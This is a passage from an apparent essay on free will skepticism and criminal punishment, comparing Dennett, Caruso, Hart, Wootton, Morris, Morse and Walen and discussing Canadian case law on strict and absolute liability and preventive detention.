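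In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that praise and blame help people become better at noticing moral considerations and governing themselves by them. He thinks the practice of holding people responsible is justified because it cultivates this kind of agency, so a particular act of blame can be fair even if it teaches nobody anything. His account is plausible for a parent's criticism or a friend's complaint, but it gives much less support to long prison sentences, which can leave people worse at running their own lives.

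### Red cards and club rules

Dennett's favourite comparison is with sport. He argues that a footballer who gets a red card for a dangerous tackle deserves it, and that his childhood does not excuse him. Nobody thinks the referee has to settle the problem of free will first. The game would not survive without penalties, so players have good reason to accept them. Dennett asks skeptics whether they would abolish red cards and, if not, why the same policy should not apply to the rest of life.

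The comparison also explains why Dennett is untroubled by sharp lines between the responsible and everyone else. In his 2012 review of *Against Moral Responsibility*, an earlier book by Waller, he mentions the baseball rule that makes a 350-foot hit a home run and a 348-foot hit just a fly ball. Nature contains no such boundary, but Dennett thinks the rule is fair because the people likely to play have negotiated it and can reconsider it.

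Waller had objected that agreeing to play does not make a game fair. A tennis player who agrees to wear ten-pound combat boots against an opponent in proper shoes is still in an unfair match. Dennett answers that a game almost everyone agrees to play is probably about as fair as anyone could devise. Tom Clark, who runs a website on naturalism, also objects in Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012) that a sports season starts again from zero and matches players of similar ability, whereas in life nothing resets and advantages accumulate. Clark and Waller are more convincing here. A footballer who dislikes the rules can take up tennis, but the only alternative Dennett offers to living under society's rules is to be a hermit on an island, and agreement counts for less when the alternative is so bad.

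Dennett describes responsible adults as members of a Moral Agents Club. Members can sign contracts, make promises that others rely on, and go about without supervision. In return, they accept that others will hold them to account. Someone who signs a contract with a penalty clause and then refuses to pay can expect a lawsuit and, if he defies the court, the eventual loss of his liberty. Dennett calls this a wonderful bargain, and he denies that anyone has been coerced into it.

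### What Dennett and Caruso would do with the same offender

Caruso asks whether Dennett's kind of desert is enough to justify retributive punishment. If it isn't, Caruso has trouble seeing what he and Dennett disagree about, since skeptics already accept forward-looking reasons for sanctions. If it is, then Dennett has found a forward-looking reason to go on treating offenders much as retributivists do. Caruso calls this position "quasi-retributive" and objects that, in practice, a court that asks only whether the offender was competent and had a guilty mind at the time of the crime will not go on to consider poverty, violence at home or bad schools. Clark objects mostly to Dennett's wording. He thinks Dennett should drop the phrase "just deserts" because it suggests that an offender's suffering is good in itself, which Dennett does not believe.

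Dennett replies that he rejects retributivism too, and calls it a hopeless muddle. He thinks punishment is good in the way food and water are, because people cannot do without it. Kant thought murderers awaiting execution should die even if the world were about to end, and Dennett suspects that almost nobody now agrees. Caruso thinks the idea behind Kant's view is still widespread. One of his cases is a man who murders everyone else on a remote island that he can never leave and nobody will ever visit. The man is too full of rage to reform. Dennett's theory gives no reason to punish him. As with Caruso's all-knowing judge, anyone who thinks the man still deserves to suffer believes in basic desert.

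Caruso is right that Dennett bases desert on consequences, as Dennett openly says. But desert in Dennett's account is still more than a new name for consequences, because a judge who followed his rules would have to acquit a defendant who had not knowingly broken the law, even if convicting him would be useful.

Cases of luck show how far Dennett's idea of desert depends on rules. Two drivers speed home, and one hits a bump and kills a bystander. Dennett accepts that the law may convict this driver of something serious, although the other was merely lucky. He thinks people should reduce such cases where they can and otherwise put up with them, as they do when a tennis player loses because he tripped over a turtle on the court. But bad luck is harder to accept when it sends a driver to prison for years than when it loses a player a match, and Caruso is right to press Dennett on this.

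Dennett and Caruso differ most over an offender who is no longer dangerous. Boudry's review of their book discusses their example of a pill that removes every criminal tendency without side effects. Caruso accepts that, once a murderer had taken it, society would have no reason to confine him for even a day. Dennett says that the laws of such a society would not command or deserve respect. Boudry points out that every murderer could in effect kill once without punishment.

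Ordinary fraud raises the same issue. The Tufts interview begins with an accountant who has embezzled hundreds of thousands of dollars, pleads that he grew up poor, and has embezzled before. According to Philosophy Now's *Just Deserts*, Dennett sees no point in quarantining an embezzler and would jail him for flouting the club's rules. The principle of least infringement would probably limit Caruso to keeping the accountant away from other people's money.

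Dennett may be more lenient than Caruso toward a mugger who stays dangerous. He wants drastically shorter sentences and far less imprisonment, and he thinks the prisons that hold most white-collar criminals are a good model for all other prisons. The mugger would serve a fixed term in such a prison and then get his rights back. Under Caruso's quarantine model, the state could hold him much longer if regular reviews showed that he was still a threat. Dennett expects that few people would gladly give up their moral responsibility if that meant indefinite quarantine instead of a fixed punishment.

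Caruso and Dennett would sometimes do the same thing but describe it differently. Both admire South Africa's decision after apartheid to establish the truth about past crimes without seeking retribution. Caruso sees this as a choice to look forward, while Dennett sees it as a pardon, which, unlike an excuse, implies that the person was responsible.

Dennett also doubts that quarantine could work without punishment, because some people would refuse to cooperate. Boudry thinks Caruso can answer this. If a man breaks quarantine, the authorities can lock him in a hotel room, and if he coughs in the staff's faces, they can push his food through a hatch. They are only containing him more securely, as a zoo does when it raises the fence after a tiger escapes. Boudry is right that none of this has to be punishment, but he doubts that even Caruso would go through with it. If the man damages the room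 and never pays for it, Caruso's position seems to let us tell him only that he is still a risk.

### Whether the two levels hold together

Smart thought that theories of this sort lead to rule worship. If a rule matters only because it does good, he saw no sense in following it when breaking it would plainly do more good. Shariff's experiment includes such a case. The treated killer is harmless, and by stipulation detaining him longer would deter nobody, so a judge who sentenced him anyway could appeal only to the rule.

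Dennett's best reply is that judges who waived punishment whenever it seemed useless would be following a different rule, and people tempted to kill would find out about it. Rawls made a similar point by imagining an institution whose officials could secretly punish innocent people when this would do enough good. Once citizens knew about it, they could never be sure whether a convict had done anything, and they would have reason to fear for themselves. The benefits of criminal law depend on judges basing punishment on what people did, so a legislator who cares about effects has a reason to forbid judges to calculate them. This reply works for courts, which act in public and deal with similar cases repeatedly. It does not show that Shariff's killer himself benefits from his extra years in prison.

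A different practice might also have better effects. Caruso argues that the quarantine model could pass Dennett's test if it made people safer with fewer drawbacks. Waller points to no-blame systems in air traffic control and medicine, where people admit their mistakes more readily because nobody will punish them for it. Dennett replies that such systems work only because punishment remains possible. For example, a doctor who fabricates evidence for his own competency hearing can still end up in court. That is a good argument for keeping some punishment, but it does not show how much, since it is consistent with the practices of both Norway and the United States.

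Dennett also cites an experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler in which people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. Several later attempts to repeat the result failed, so the experiment is weak evidence that society needs desert. The two-level theory is coherent, but whether it favours anything like present punishment is largely an empirical question, and Dennett was more confident of the answer than the evidence justifies.

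### People outside the club

In a lecture reported by Bowdoin College, Dennett said that others will hold a person responsible if his brain had the competence of a moral agent "at the relevant time". Those who lack that competence are not held responsible. Dennett notes that nobody tries to reason with bears or babies. The state may restrain either a madman or a culprit to keep the public safe, but it may punish only the culprit.

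People who are not counted as responsible escape blame, but they also lose freedom. Dennett says that society gives people who cannot exercise normal caution less liberty than it gives competent adults. A defendant found not guilty by reason of insanity may spend longer in hospital than he would have spent in prison. Dennett thinks that most people, even unlucky ones, want to be counted as responsible, and keeping their freedom is one good reason why they might.

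Parents who take away a child's privileges after he hits someone are already treating him partly as a member of the moral community, and Dennett thinks children gradually learn to make themselves responsible this way. Vargas's theory supports this practice well, because the blame helps to build the ability it presupposes. The theory gives no such reason to blame someone who will never acquire that ability.

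The line is harder to defend for people than for baseballs. Dennett compares it to the minimum driving age, which is fair even though it ignores small differences in maturity. But a licensing office has to deal with millions of teenagers, whereas a criminal court examines one defendant at a time and can consider how well he responds to reasons. The court therefore has less excuse for treating someone just above the line as though he were fully competent.

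The effects of punishment do not fully explain why the state should excuse people such as the insane. Bentham argued that punishing them is pointless because threats cannot influence them. Hart replied that this does not follow, since punishing them might still deter sane people who would otherwise hope to fake madness. He valued excuses because they let people largely decide by their own choices whether the law will punish them, and plan their lives accordingly. Hart was willing to keep that protection even if a law without excuses would prevent more crime.

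## Conviction without proof of a guilty mind

Hart's protection means that someone who does great harm without a guilty mind can be acquitted even if he seems likely to do it again. Barbara Wootton, a social scientist who had also been a magistrate for decades, thought the protection was not worth this risk. In *Crime and the Criminal Law*, Wootton (1963) proposed that a court should first ask only whether the defendant did the forbidden act. If he did, the court would convict him, and the conviction would mean only that he had done it. The court would then consider his state of mind to decide how to prevent a repetition.

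Wootton thought intention mattered, but that lawyers had put it in the wrong place by making it part of the definition of a crime. She listed the plea of an unexpected seizure at the wheel among the devices lawyers use to bring the guilty mind back into offences that do not mention it. Under her scheme, a court would presumably convict the woman who had her first seizure while driving, and then do roughly what the licensing agency does now.

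### Wootton's reasons

Wootton thought that if the purpose of criminal law is to prevent harm, it makes no sense to ignore harm that nobody intended. In 1961 the courts of England and Wales convicted 299 people of causing death by dangerous driving, more than five times the number they convicted of murder and 85% more than the number they convicted of all other kinds of homicide together. Hardly any of these drivers meant to kill. Wootton thought that in a society full of machines, careless people did at least as much damage as wicked ones, and that the founders of the legal tradition could not have foreseen this.

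Wootton also thought that punishment was failing. Convictions had risen by nearly 60% in ten years, and the offenders with the most court appearances were the most likely to return. In one group of 318 persistent offenders, 58% of those with fewer than ten previous court appearances were reconvicted within two or three years, compared with 81% of those with twenty to twenty-nine. She admitted that punishment might be making these people worse or simply failing to cure them. Neither explanation shows that courts would do better by convicting people who were not at fault.

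Wootton next argued that the courts had already largely dropped the requirement of a guilty mind, since most of the cases they heard probably needed no proof of one. A man who drove while impaired by drink could not escape conviction by showing that he had no idea the drink would affect him. The judge Lord Devlin tried to preserve the link between crime and wickedness by separating these offences from real crimes. He called real crimes "sins with legal definitions", and compared the rest to keeping a library book too long. He said a crime was real if a good citizen would feel guilty about committing it. Wootton replied that this was circular, because one could identify a good citizen only by whether he felt guilty about the crimes on Devlin's list.

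Wootton's most original argument concerns people whose minds are abnormal. Since 1957, English law had allowed a jury to convict a killer of manslaughter instead of murder if an abnormality of mind had substantially impaired his responsibility. Wootton studied the Home Office's files on 199 cases in which defendants raised this defence, and about three quarters succeeded. Juries seemed to decide by whether the defendant had a psychiatric history, or sometimes by sympathy. She thought only compassion could explain the verdict on an army major who had smothered his baby, who had Down's syndrome, after reading about the condition in a public library.

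In one of these cases, the Lord Chief Justice conceded that medical knowledge at the time could not prove whether a man had been unable to resist his impulse or had simply not resisted it. Wootton thought no future discovery would help, because nobody can experience another person's mind from the inside. Experience can, however, disprove a forecast that a man will respond to treatment. She therefore wanted courts to stop asking who could have done otherwise. She expected the division between prisons and hospitals to disappear, with both becoming "places of safety" where staff gave each offender whatever treatment seemed likely to work.

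Wootton insisted that her scheme did not require determinism. Pereboom and Caruso argue that nobody has the control that desert requires, whereas she thought courts could leave open whether anyone has that control.

Wootton's argument about impulses supports less than she wanted, because most disputes about a guilty mind are not about self-control. A court may need to know whether a traveller knew there was heroin in her suitcase, or whether a man who took someone else's umbrella thought it was his own. These are ordinary questions of fact, and judges answer them from the evidence, as they do when they decide who held the knife in a stabbing. Forecasts of how an offender will behave are also harder to check than Wootton suggested, because a man who stays locked up cannot show that he would have behaved well if released.

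### Hart's aim and Hart's limit

Hart criticised Wootton's ideas in a 1962 lecture, which she answered in her own, and he returned to them in 1964. His essays on the subject appeared together in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He agreed with her more than her tone suggests. The legal philosopher John Gardner writes that Hart saw nothing appealing in suffering as such, so any case for punishment had to depend on its good consequences. According to *Is Hart's Rationale for Legal Excuses Workable?* (1969), he also denied that useless punishment could be justified, even for people who were fully guilty.

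Unlike Wootton, Hart separated the aim of punishment from its distribution, meaning the rules about who may be punished and how much. He thought the state should punish to reduce crime, but should punish only people who broke the law voluntarily, even when punishing others would be useful. In the same way, surgeons aim to cure people but need a competent patient's consent, even when operating without it would cure more of them. Rawls had defended a similar rule by pointing to the benefits of an institution that follows it. Hart thought fairness to the individual was a reason for the rule in its own right, so he would keep it even if that meant somewhat more crime.

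Hart explained this fairness by comparing excuses with the rules about contracts and wills. A court will not enforce a contract that someone signed at gunpoint, because contracts exist so that people can arrange their affairs by choosing, and she did not choose this one. Whether she was to blame for signing has little to do with it. Hart thought criminal law could also be a system that gives effect to choice. The legislature announces the punishment for theft and leaves each person to decide whether to steal. Someone who wants to stay out of prison can usually do so, and someone who steals anyway at least knew what the punishment would be.

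In an English case of 1983, a man without this protection was convicted of an offence he could not avoid once police officers had hold of him. A hospital had told the man, who was drunk, to leave. The officers found him slumped in a corridor, took him out to the road, put him in their car and then charged him with being drunk on a highway. The courts upheld his conviction.

Hart pointed out that under Wootton's scheme every accidental blow would in principle be a matter for official investigation, in case the person who struck it had a condition that needed treatment. Anyone can trip on a staircase and knock someone down, so everyone would be somewhat exposed to this. Police and prosecutors would ignore most of these accidents, but people would then depend on officials' good sense for a freedom they now have by right. Hart also noted that some acts are crimes only because of the intention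 behind them. A man who puts sugar in his wife's tea, believing that it is arsenic, has attempted murder, although an observer would see only a man making tea. Wootton had noticed a similar difficulty with theft, so she did not propose to remove the requirement of a guilty mind from every crime at once.

Hart also objected that people do not experience one another merely as causes of pain. A light blow struck on purpose means something that a much heavier accidental one does not. Wootton replied that the psychological injury could be counted as further damage, in addition to the physical injury. Her reply seems to miss Hart's point, since the victim feels the psychological injury only because she already distinguishes between an attack and an accident.

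Wootton's better reply was that Hart kept asking whom it was fair to punish, when she was proposing a system in which a sentence need not be a punishment. This is a reasonable complaint about his vocabulary, but most of his argument still holds. Two years in a place of safety wreck a woman's plans as thoroughly as two years in prison, and if she was sent there for an accident, no choice of hers could have prevented it.

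Hart was prepared to accept part of Wootton's doctrine. A review of *The Morality of the Criminal Law, Two Lectures* describes what he called a moderate form of it, under which the prosecution would still have to prove the guilty mind, but the defendant could not use mental abnormality to avoid conviction. Judges would consider the abnormality only after conviction. This removes the questions that Wootton had shown to be hardest to answer and keeps those about the guilty mind, as in the suitcase and umbrella examples. It fits less well with Hart's own reasons, since a man whose illness left him unable to obey the law had no more chance to avoid conviction than the drunk in the police car.

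In *The Hart/Wootton Debate*, Nayfeld thinks philosophers declared Hart the winner too quickly. On his reading, Wootton did not want courts to ask whether a defendant had a fair chance to stay within the law. He thinks her scheme resembles an increasingly popular approach to rehabilitation, which matches treatment to an offender's risk of reoffending and the needs behind it. The comparison makes her scheme look much more practical. But these programmes normally receive offenders whom a court has already convicted in the ordinary way, so we could learn little from their success about dropping proof of a guilty mind from the trial.

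### A guilty mind without basic desert

Retributivists have reason to require a guilty mind because someone who did not knowingly do wrong does not deserve to suffer. Hart gives a different reason, which a free will skeptic can accept. It requires that people can understand the law and guide their conduct by it, as skeptics grant most adults can, but not that they are the ultimate source of their own character. Even if earlier causes determined all my choices, I would still be better off under a law that responds to them than under one that can seize me whatever I choose.

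Hart's fairness rule differs from desert because it only exempts people who did not act voluntarily and never supplies a reason to punish anyone. For Hart, that reason comes from the separate aim of preventing crime. Caruso's example of a murderer on a remote island shows the difference. Punishing the murderer there would prevent no crime, so Hart has no reason to make him suffer, but someone who believes in desert does.

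Hart's argument shows that the law could abandon desert and still require a guilty mind. It does not settle how the state should treat people who had a fair chance to obey, or justify the sentences they receive. Pereboom could say that a person's choice to steal is a poor reason for others to use them as an example if their character and circumstances made that choice inevitable.

### Three classes of offence

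Legislatures began creating offences that required no guilty mind in the middle of the nineteenth century, when they started to regulate factories and the sale of food. For a long time, Canadian judges thought they had only two options. They could require proof of a guilty mind, as the Supreme Court did in 1957 for possession of drugs, or convict without it, as it did in 1970 when a fish company possessed undersized lobsters.

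The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) created a third option. The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the site bordered a creek and had once been covered with freshwater springs, which disappeared under the material that the company dumped. Prosecutors charged the city with polluting the water. Speaking for a unanimous court, Justice Brian Dickson divided offences into three classes:

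- For offences that require a guilty mind, the prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Nearly all traditional crimes belong here.
- For strict liability offences, the prosecution need only prove the act, but the defendant can escape by showing that he probably took all reasonable care or made a reasonable mistake about the facts.
- For absolute liability offences, proof of the act is enough, and no amount of care is a defence.

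Wootton and many English lawyers used "strict" and "absolute" almost interchangeably, but in Canada the difference can decide a case. A driver might break the speed limit because his speedometer is faulty. He can defend himself by showing that he had good reason to trust it if speeding is a strict liability offence, but not if it is an absolute liability offence. In one such case, the trial judge and the first appeal judge both thought the liability was strict, but the Quebec Court of Appeal allowed a further appeal and ordered a sentencing hearing.

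Dickson classed the pollution offence as one of strict liability and left it to the city to show at a new trial that it had been careful. He also established a presumption that, as *Absolute Liability Offences* explains, judges are to treat regulatory offences as strict liability unless the legislature has made it clear that the act alone is enough for guilt.

Some of Dickson's reasons matter for Wootton because they concern prevention. A company that already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if no precaution will count in its favour. Absolute liability might still persuade it to leave a dangerous business, so the argument isn't conclusive. But even someone who cares only about reducing harm can have a reason to ask about fault before conviction. Dickson made defendants prove their own care because a company knows what precautions it took, while a prosecutor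 usually does not.

Libman's *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?* describes strict liability as a halfway house between the other two classes of offence, but it is harsher than it first appears. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), a misleading advertising case, a narrow majority of the Supreme Court left the burden of proving care on the defendant, although the offence carried up to five years in prison. Someone who was careful but cannot prove it may therefore still be jailed.

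### Where Canada drew the line at prison

British Columbia went further by making it an absolute liability offence to drive while banned or suspended. Proof of driving was enough to convict, whether or not the driver knew about the ban, and the penalty was at least seven days in jail. A driver whose notice of suspension was lost in the post would have had no defence.

*Reference Re Section 94(2) of the Motor Vehicle Act (B.C.)* (1985) held that a driving law combining absolute liability with imprisonment was invalid. No driver was on trial, because the case began when the provincial government asked the courts whether the law was valid. Section 7 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms forbids the state to take away anyone's life, liberty or security except in accordance with the principles of fundamental justice. Justice Antonio Lamer of the Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that convicting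 someone who has not really done anything wrong offends those principles, and that imprisoning the person also takes away liberty. He allowed that the state might justify an exception in extraordinary conditions such as war or an epidemic, but at other times administrative convenience would not be enough.

Absolute liability offences remained valid where they could not lead to prison. British Columbia's Offence Act came to bar jail for such offences, and for that reason the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld one in *R. v. Pontes (P.)* (1995), which again concerned driving while banned. Law is Cool's *Absolute Liability & the Charter* (2007) quotes the majority's further point that even failing to pay the fine could not lead to jail.

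Lamer thought there was something unjust in convicting a faultless person whatever the penalty, but section 7 lets a court act on that injustice only if life, liberty or security is also at stake. His reasoning therefore doesn't imply that fines without fault are fair. The distinction between fines and imprisonment comes partly from the wording of the Charter. A ruinous fine can do more damage than a week in jail, and Wootton herself quoted a lawyer's warning that a conviction for a minor trading offence could destroy a merchant's business.

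Canadian courts require more fault for some crimes than for others. According to *Section 7 and the Principles of Fundamental Justice*, they have accepted that falling short of what a reasonable person would have done can be enough for dangerous driving or manslaughter. Murder requires more, and the legal scholar Kent Roach notes that Canadian courts, unlike American ones, struck down felony murder, the rule that makes someone a murderer if a death results from another serious crime he was committing, even if he never expected anyone to die. Manslaughter, like murder, can bring a life sentence, so the length of imprisonment cannot fully explain the difference. The judges were also concerned with the stigma of calling someone a murderer.

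Severity therefore seems to include both what a person loses and what a conviction implies about him. Wootton hoped to remove the implication by making conviction mean only that he did the act. Even if the public came to understand conviction that way, a faultless person could still lose his liberty, because a court under her scheme could convict him and then, on expert advice, send him to a place of safety for as long as the danger lasted. Canada confines some faultless people, such as patients with dangerous illnesses, without needing to convict them first. To adopt Wootton's scheme, a Canadian legislature would have to persuade the judges that a place of safety is not a prison.

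## The case that responsible people may be restrained only for what they deserve

The American philosopher Herbert Morris argued in "Persons and Punishment" (1968) that a system like Wootton's would wrong competent adults even if its places of safety were comfortable and the treatment worked, because what happened to them would no longer depend on their choices. He concluded that people have a right to be punished. Other philosophers and lawyers have argued on similar grounds that the state may restrain a responsible adult only as much as she deserves.

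### The right to be punished

Morris imagined two societies. In the first, rules forbid violence and fraud, and everyone is safer because others restrain themselves. Someone who breaks the rules enjoys this safety without restraining himself, and punishment removes his unfair advantage. Once he has served his sentence, he has settled his debt. In the second society, people regard a harmful act as a symptom of illness. Since the patient has no debt to settle, doctors treat him until he recovers, however minor the act that brought him in. They also have no reason to wait for a harmful act before starting treatment.

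Suppose a woman punches a colleague. In the first society, she gets a short sentence she could have known about in advance. In the second, doctors who find persistent aggression may hold her for years, and with a good enough test they might have detained her before she hit anyone. Morris thought that others treat her as a person only if they let her choices determine what happens to her and respond to those choices as hers. Hart also wanted the law to respect choice, but for him this only limited whom the state may punish. Morris drew the stronger conclusion that an offender can demand punishment instead of treatment.

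In *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity*, Elzein (2025) lists what Morris thought people would lose under the treatment system. They would have the status of animals, could take no satisfaction in their achievements, would depend on other people's compassion or desire for control, and would face therapies that changed them against their will. He also thought people have a concept of cruel punishment but none of cruel treatment, so patients would lack the safeguards that defendants have.

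Elzein replies that much of this describes bad medicine. Doctors now recognise that forcing electroconvulsive therapy on an unsedated patient is cruel, and people recovering from addiction celebrate a year without drugs. She thinks Morris's argument really supports a right to take responsibility, by which she means sincerely committing oneself to a task or to making amends. A child can take responsibility for feeding a hamster even though nobody thinks she deserves to suffer if she forgets. Skeptics about desert can respect this right, and Elzein argues that Caruso's policies on poverty, schools and mental health care would help more people exercise it.

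Morris's two societies do not show that an offender's suffering is good in itself, so Elzein has a good answer to anyone who uses them to defend basic desert. But her comparison with medicine does not remove the worry that confinement would have no fixed end date. Modern medicine protects competent patients mainly by letting them refuse treatment and go home, whereas a dangerous offender under quarantine might be free to refuse treatment but could not leave.

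### Desert as a reason and as a limit

The American legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a more thorough retributivism in *Placing Blame* (1997). He holds that an offender's desert is by itself a sufficient reason to punish him, and that the state may not punish him more than he deserves. Many people would punish the guilty to reduce crime and use desert only to cap the sentence. Moore thinks their own judgments commit them to accepting desert as a sufficient reason too. He asks them to consider a vicious murderer whose punishment would prevent no further crime, and expects that most would still want him punished.

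Because this reaction might come from vengefulness, Moore asks his readers what they would feel if they had committed the murder themselves. He expects that decent people would feel guilty enough to think they ought to suffer, and he says it would be condescending to hold other murderers to a lower standard. But this guilt may not show that murderers deserve to suffer. Guilt also makes people want to repair the harm and never repeat it, and a skeptic can approve of both wishes without agreeing that the murderer ought to suffer.

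Moore's limit applies only to punishment. If officials detain a man because he is dangerous, without claiming he deserves it, they have not punished him more than he deserves. A retributivist who objects to this detention needs a further argument that the state may not confine responsible people merely for being dangerous. Morris's argument about choice is the obvious candidate.

Caruso doubts that the limit set by desert protects people even from punishment. About one in seven prisoners in the United States is serving life or a term longer than they can expect to live, although American courts have long said that sentences should be proportionate. Terry Nichols, an accomplice in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, received 161 life sentences. A retributivist can call many such sentences excessive, but Caruso replies that there is no agreed scale for how many years a crime deserves. His own maximum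 of about 20 years has a similar weakness, since he takes it from Norway rather than deriving it from how dangerous people are. Legislators probably have to choose the number in any system with a fixed limit.

### A message to a fellow citizen

In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), Duff argues that punishment should communicate with the offender. A court that convicts a burglar addresses him as a citizen who shares the law with his victims. It tells him that he wronged them and tries to get him to see this for himself. Duff thinks words alone are too easy to ignore, so he would add unpaid work or a prison term, which keeps the burglar's attention on what he did and gives him a way to apologise that his victims can take seriously.

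The burglar may hear all this and remain unmoved. Duff thinks the state has to respect that, so the sentence ends whether or not it has changed him. He also objects to relying on threats alone, which Hegel compared to raising a stick at a dog. But Duff's argument assumes that the court has the standing to speak for a community that the burglar belongs to. He admits that a society may lose that standing if it has treated an offender as an outsider all his life. This is a large concession, since many prisoners grew up in the conditions that Caruso blames for crime.

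Pereboom and Caruso also want staff to reason with offenders, so they and Duff disagree mainly about whether the message must come with a burden. McCormick (2023), in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, gives an example that favours Duff, although she presents it as a problem about the dignity of victims. A man sexually assaults a student at a party, and a court finds him guilty. The judge decides that the trial has frightened him enough to make him harmless. On Caruso's principles, the state then seems to have no ground for detaining him. Even if it detained him for a year, it would then aim to reintegrate him into the small college where he and his victim take the same classes.

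McCormick thinks the man's immediate release would devastate the victim. A college could keep him out of her classes as a safety measure, and the verdict has already publicly established that he wronged her. But in a country where prison is the usual sign that the state takes a crime seriously, she could reasonably conclude that it considers this one minor. Another country might use a different sign. This example is therefore good support for some public way of marking a grave wrong, but weaker support for making him suffer.

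### The gap between desert and disease

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse applied ideas about choice and desert to people who are dangerous and responsible but whom the state has no further ground to punish. In *Neither Desert nor Disease*, Morse (1999) argues that the law generally confines people either because they have committed a crime and deserve it, or because a mental disorder makes them dangerous and unable to respond to reasons. Neither reason applies to a sane man who has served his full sentence for rape and privately expects to rape again, or to a man with a violent temper who has never hurt anyone. The law leaves both men free, apart from some exceptions that courts have allowed.

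Morse would leave most of this gap open. Someone who can respond to reasons can decide against a crime until the moment he commits it, and officials who lock him up beforehand treat his decision as already made. Officials are also poor at predicting who will be violent, and Caruso cites Morse's objection to detaining people because of a test that often gives false positives. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are going to commit a serious assault. A test that is right about 90% of them and 90% of everyone else would flag 900 future attackers and 9,900 other people, so eleven of every twelve people detained because of it would not have committed one.

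Morse proposes narrowing the gap mostly through criminal law. A repeat offender may deserve a longer sentence than a first offender, and a legislature can punish more of the steps towards a crime. He also suggests punishing people for recklessness if they know they are very likely to do serious harm and do nothing about it. The man who hid his seizures from the licensing agency comes close to this, since he could have removed the danger by giving up his car.

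This proposal is harder to apply to a man who fears his own temper. He may not know what he must do to stay within the law, short of asking to be locked up. The best evidence that he knew he was dangerous might be something he told a therapist, so the new offence could give dangerous people a reason to avoid therapy.

Morse has argued elsewhere that the law should excuse severe psychopaths because they cannot grasp moral reasons. If it did, the state could commit some of the most dangerous people in the gap to hospital, and they would lose the protection of a fixed sentence.

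In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse (2011) resists stretching the category of disease much further. He describes the commitment of sexual predators as blatantly punishment by other means, despite the Supreme Court's approval, and finds other attempts to expand the category artificial or unworkable. He considers it coherent to detain people simply to prevent harm, but politically and practically unacceptable. He accepts that restricting detention to cases of genuine desert or genuine disease will make the public less safe, so someone who disagrees with him needs to say how much liberty the extra safety is worth.

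### Why the state may isolate a carrier of disease

Quarantine seems to conflict with the view that responsible people may be restrained only for what they deserve. Hardly anyone objects if the state isolates a woman with infectious tuberculosis, even if she is sane and has committed no crime. Defenders of the view usually answer that she cannot become safe by choosing to, because she spreads the disease by breathing. The state can isolate her without doubting her good will, but to lock up a potential attacker, who will harm people only if he decides to, it must assume that he will choose badly.

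This answer needs some adjustment, because the woman could choose to stay at home. But then she would give up roughly the same freedom an isolation order takes from her. If she has a duty to keep away from other people while she is infectious, the order only enforces it. The potential attacker has no duty to shut himself away, since he can meet his obligations to his neighbours by leaving them alone. So the distinction seems to depend on whether a person can avoid endangering others without giving up her freedom.

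Put that way, the distinction is close to the principle of least infringement, which Caruso used to argue that people with HIV should be left at liberty. Morris and Morse would go further, because they think that someone who can choose to be safe has a claim to be left to choose, even if the odds that they will choose safely are not especially good.

Caruso tries to show that retributivists are already willing to detain people who do not deserve it. He imagines a man who has been secretly drugged and is virtually certain to commit a brutal murder within the next week, while the drug lasts. There is no antidote, and he is too strong for supervision to control him. Everyone Caruso has asked would detain him for the week. Corrado would too, because he thinks the drug has destroyed the man's ability to respond to reasons, which puts him in the same position as a patient with a dangerous mental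 illness. Caruso accepts this explanation. The case therefore refutes only the view that desert is the sole ground for confining anyone, which Morse never held.

Typhoid Mary is a more difficult case because she could have chosen not to endanger others. New York released her in 1910 after she promised to stop cooking for a living. She went back to it under a false name, and in 1915 investigators traced an outbreak at a maternity hospital to her kitchen. The city then confined her until she died in 1938. If responsible people may be confined only for what they deserve, the city should have prosecuted her for endangering others and released her at the end of her sentence, even if everyone expected her to start cooking again. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept, and some retributivists have looked for a way to avoid it.

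### When someone loses the presumption

Alec Walen, an American philosopher of law, argues in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011) that the state must normally presume that people will obey the law. Officials therefore may not confine someone because they predict that he will choose to commit a crime. But Walen thinks a person can forfeit this presumption by committing crimes, just as he can forfeit his liberty. On his account, the state can then detain some convicted people for long periods while still respecting them as autonomous.

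Walen's account would allow a two-part punishment for the man who has served his sentence for rape and expects to do it again. He would first spend some years in prison whether or not he was still dangerous. He would then lose the presumption for a further period, during which the state could detain him only if it had good evidence that he was dangerous. A shoplifter would never lose the presumption, because losing it is itself a punishment and has to be proportionate to the crime.

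According to Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State*, it is difficult to see how an offender can deserve detention that continues after he has completed the punishment he deserves. Walen can answer that the offender has not completed that punishment, because he still lacks the presumption. Duff considered a similar exception for people who repeatedly commit serious violent crimes and might thereby lose their place among their fellow citizens.

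Under this scheme, two equally guilty men could both lose the presumption, yet one would go home because experts thought him harmless, while the other might spend another decade in custody. Walen can say that they received the same punishment, just as two drivers do if both lose their licences and only one needs to drive to work. But the comparison is strained when the difference is ten years in custody. Walen also has to explain why someone who can still choose to obey the law should lose the benefit of the doubt for reasons that lie entirely in his past. An employer can refuse to trust a former embezzler with the accounts, but the embezzler remains free to work elsewhere.

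Even so, the proposal improves on extending an offender's detention when his sentence runs out. A court would have to announce at sentencing that the offender had lost the presumption, and it could do so only if the crime was grave enough, however dangerous he later seemed.

### Caruso's reply

In his 2021 reply to Walen, Caruso answers criticisms of his own book and does not discuss the lost-status proposal. But some of those criticisms also concern why a person's past acts should matter. Walen argued that if officials call people to account only for the sake of future benefits, nothing in the practice itself confines it to wrongdoers. Caruso responds with the example of Jack, who steals his neighbour's newspaper every morning. Asking someone else, Jill, to apologise would be useless, because only Jack can reform himself or repair the relationship. So even a forward-looking practice has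 to establish who did what.

Walen also suggested that skepticism would make contracts worthless. If an ordinary adult has no more control than someone whom neuroscientists have manipulated, a seller who promised 100 widgets could always get out of the deal by pleading that earlier causes made her sign. Caruso replies that a valid contract requires only that capable people agree to it voluntarily. A court can order the seller to compensate the buyer without thinking that she deserves to suffer. This reply is strong and covers most of civil law.

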